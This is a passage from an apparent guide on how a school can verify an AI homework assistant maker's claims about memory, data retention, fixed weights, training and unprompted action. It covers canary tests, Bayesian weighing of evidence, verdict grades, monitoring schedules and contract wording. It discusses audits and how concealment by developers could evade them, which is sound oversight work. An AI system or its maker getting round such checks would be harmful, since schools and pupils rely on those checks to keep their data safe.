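| Statement | Evidence | Defeaters excluded | Defeaters still open |
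|---|---|---|---|
| No memory after one hour | No match in 400 open questions; 203 of 400 in the forced choice; product memory is off | A memory written overnight, since some canaries waited a week | The maker turns product memory on; a store is missing from the inventory |
| No retention beyond three exceptions | Canaries left the abuse log and its backups on time | None that matter | Error reports still held canaries on day 66 |
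| Weights fixed until the next version | One fingerprint on 60 machines on each of three dates | A nightly adapter on every machine | A change on a few machines, or one reversed between visits |
| No training on pupils' text | The maker's training records show no such job | Training by the maker | Training by the model host, which offered only a SOC 2 report |
| No unprompted action | No event in 7,200 idle device-hours; a month of actions matched to requests | A message sent once a year, since the auditor read the scheduler | A program at a supplier that the audit left out |

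The canaries in the error reports show that the retention statement is false, however good the other results are. The maker can delete the reports sooner or add them to its exceptions, but either change creates a new statement that needs its own check.

The school should write down why it dismissed each defeater and what it assumed. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends this so that reviewers can reopen a doubt when circumstances change. For example, the school dismissed the yearly message because it wasn't in the scheduler, assuming that the product has only one scheduler. If the maker adds another, the record shows which doubt to reopen.

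### How much a clean result should change the school's mind

Let p be the probability, before a test, that a claim is false, and d the chance that the test would have caught a breach. If the test never raises a false alarm, a clean result leaves a probability of

P(false | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

These figures for the no-memory claim are invented. The school starts with p = 20%. One round of canary tests catches 90% of the kinds of memory that can affect a test account. The other 40% of possible memories can't affect a test account, for example because they start only after a full term of ordinary use. The chance of catching a breach is therefore d = 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, and a clean round reduces the probability from 20% to 10.3%.

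A second round of the same test cannot detect the kinds of breach that the first could not detect. The probability of missing a breach therefore falls only from 0.46 after one round to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.406 after two. If an auditor who reads the server code and searches the stores catches 80% of breaches, whether or not canaries could have found them, that inspection reduces the probability far more than any number of repeats.

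| Clean results so far | Probability that the claim is false |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| One canary round | 10.3% |
| Two canary rounds | 9.2% |
| Ten canary rounds | 9.1% |
| One canary round and one inspection | 2.2% |

A school that wrongly treated the ten rounds as independent would calculate 0.01% instead of 9.1%.

Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by comparing how likely it is if the claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. One measure they give is

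log [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)],

where E is the evidence and C the claim. The ratio inside the brackets is about 2.2 for the first canary round, 1.1 for the second and 5 for the inspection. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was equally likely either way and therefore no evidence at all.

Different methods can still share a weakness. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety system backed by both statistical testing and a formal check against its specification. In one plausible example, adding the second line of evidence cut the remaining doubt by two thirds, but an error in the specification could undermine both. They also found that a second line of evidence can sometimes lower overall confidence even when it fully supports the claim.

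The school's canary tests and inspection could share a weakness if both relied on the maker's inventory. If the auditor searched only the listed stores, the inspection might catch only 30% of the memories that canaries miss. The final probability would then be 7.5% instead of 2.2%.

The result also depends on the starting figure. With p = 50%, the same canary round and inspection leave 8.4%. The public record can't supply the right starting figure, because nobody can count the failures that never came to light. The school should therefore try several values and see whether its decision changes.

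People disagree about whether such numbers help. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that managers relied on quantitative risk estimates before the Challenger disaster, despite engineers' serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. But words can also mislead, as when decision-makers understood "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. For the school, the calculation is most useful for choosing the next test. It shows that money for a third canary round would be better spent on an inspection, and this holds for a wide range of invented figures.

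The school also shouldn't merge its results into one score. If three claims have a 2%, 5% and 10% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 17%. Barrett and colleagues found that an argument with seven parts needed 99.3% confidence in each part to reach 95% overall.

### Four grades of verdict

A parent or head teacher will probably want a short verdict on each claim. Four grades are enough:

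- **Contradicted:** a reliable observation conflicts with the statement.
- **Untested:** nobody has made an observation that could have conflicted with it. A privacy policy or a signed promise doesn't change this grade.
- **Consistent with tests:** tests or inspections that could have exposed a breach found none, but the maker could still cause one.
- **Enforced and inspected:** a technical limit prevents the breach, and an independent examiner has confirmed that the live system has this limit.

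For the homework assistant, the retention statement is contradicted. The promise not to train on pupils' text is untested, because nobody has seen the model host's records. The other three statements are consistent with tests. Finding product memory switched off does not earn the top grade, because the maker can switch it on from its own server. A narrower claim can earn a higher grade. For example, the claim that the assistant can't send email from teachers' mailboxes is enforced and inspected if the school's email system gives it no permission to do so and an examiner has checked this.

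*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four assurance levels for audits of whole AI companies. Auditors at the lowest level largely accept what the company tells them, and at the second they still assume that it isn't actively deceiving them. The third level is the first one meant to catch most concealment, and the fourth was not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026. A verdict of "consistent with tests" also calls for caution, because a developer determined to cheat could obtain it. The paper estimates that an audit at the lowest level would cost $300,000 to $600,000, though this figure is very uncertain. An audit of one small product should need less work, and several schools could share the cost.

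The grade a school requires for a claim should depend on the harm if the claim is false. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) treats this proportionality as an established norm of safety engineering, and the standard for aircraft software has five levels of rigour. If pupils only practise fractions without giving their names, "consistent with tests" is enough for the claim about memory, and the school could accept an untested claim about fixed weights. If pupils write about illness or trouble at home, the limits on retention should be enforced and inspected, because nobody can undo a leak. If the assistant can email parents, the limits on unprompted action should also be enforced and inspected. A school that can't get the grade it needs can change how it uses the assistant, for instance by removing its access to email.

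A maker whose claim gets a low grade may still be telling the truth. METR, for example, accepted Anthropic's conclusion about automated research but considered the evidence in the company's report inadequate. The maker of the homework assistant may be right that the host never trains on pupils' questions, even though neither of them has given the school a way to check.

Each verdict should also state what the examiner saw and who could change the text. The October review by Jurkovic and colleagues opens with such a statement. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

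### Events that end a verdict

A verdict applies to the system the school tested. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it "configuration drift" when changes around a model make an audit out of date, even though the model stays the same. Examples include a new tool, a different system prompt or a rule that sends some users' requests to another model. The paper proposes "live certification", in which a certificate lists the conditions it depends on and loses its status when one of them changes.

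| Event | Verdicts that lapse | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Fixed weights at once; memory and unprompted action until retested | Take new fingerprints and baseline samples; look for old canaries in the new version |
| Memory feature switched on | No memory; retention | Plant new canaries and test deletion |
| New tool or scheduler | Unprompted action; also memory, if the tool stores files | Check permissions and pending tasks; repeat the idle test |
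| Changed privacy policy | Retention; training on pupils' text | Compare the new exceptions with the old statement |
| New model host or other supplier | All | Update the inventory and repeat every check that relied on the old supplier |
| Newly published hardware flaw | Any that rely on attestation from affected machines | Check the processor model and patch level; get new reports |

Most of these events affect only the future, so the old verdict still describes the old system fairly. A hardware flaw can also undermine past evidence, because someone may have used it to forge reports before researchers published the flaw.

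The maker may not know about every change. Lee and colleagues warn that an application's owner has no control over updates made by the company behind the model. Chauvin and colleagues monitored model services hourly and found an average of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At a constant rate, the chance of at least one such change would be 19% in three months and 58% in a year (1 − e^(−0.86)). The changes were concentrated on a minority of endpoints, so a particular host may change much more or much less often than this.

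### A monitoring schedule

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends matching the frequency of checks to how fast each thing changes, with continuous automated monitoring for the fastest and annual or semiannual reviews for the slowest. The school could follow this schedule:

1. **Every day**, a script compares the maker's privacy policy, supplier list and release notes with the previous day's copies.
2. **Every week**, the script sends a fixed set of prompts from accounts without saved history and compares the replies with samples from the day of the verdict.
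3. **Every month**, a member of staff checks the assistant's permissions and pending tasks, and plants a few canaries for later questions.
4. **Every term**, the school repeats the full canary test and leaves ten accounts idle for 30 days, at a different time of year from the last test.
5. **Every year**, the auditor updates the inventory, repeats the searches and fingerprints, and reviews the dismissed defeaters.

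Any event in the table should prompt an immediate check, even if no scheduled check is due. If nobody carries out a scheduled check, the verdict should expire on a date set in advance. One year is a reasonable limit for the homework assistant because its next audit is due then.

### Contract wording

In March 2026 the US General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, proposed a contract clause with similar conditions for AI systems. Fox Rothschild (2026) explains that it would bar contractors and their AI suppliers from using government inputs and outputs to train or improve their systems. Contractors would also have to delete the data when the contract ends, certify the deletion in writing and give notice of certain changes. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), the clause would take precedence over the seller's own terms. A school needs the same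 rule because the maker could otherwise weaken its promises by changing the terms on its website.

The Australian Government Solicitor's *Legal update no. 327* describes another set of model clauses, which covers custom chatbots as well as sellers who use AI in their work. The EU's model clauses were updated in March 2025, but Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, criticised the update as minor and found little in the official commentary on how to apply the clauses.

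The school could start from the following wording and have a lawyer adapt it. The release number and time limits are invented.

> This agreement covers release 4.2 of the assistant, with the model version, weight fingerprints, settings, tools, suppliers and retention periods listed in Annex A. The Supplier shall give the School 30 days' written notice before changing any item in Annex A, or before enabling any feature that stores pupils' text or acts without a request, and shall not apply a change to the School's accounts until the School accepts it in writing. The Supplier may apply an urgent security fix without prior notice or acceptance, but shall give notice within two working days after the change. The Supplier shall not use pupils' text, or anything derived from it, including ratings and usage records, to train any model. The School or its auditor may plant test data and search for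 it in every store listed in Annex A, including the model host's. The Supplier shall bind every company listed in Annex A to these terms, which override the Supplier's online terms and policies.

The maker can agree to the notice period only if the model host gives it at least as much warning. If the host refuses, the contract should say so and require the maker to tell the school within a day of learning about a change. The school would then rely on its weekly comparison to detect changes the host doesn't announce.
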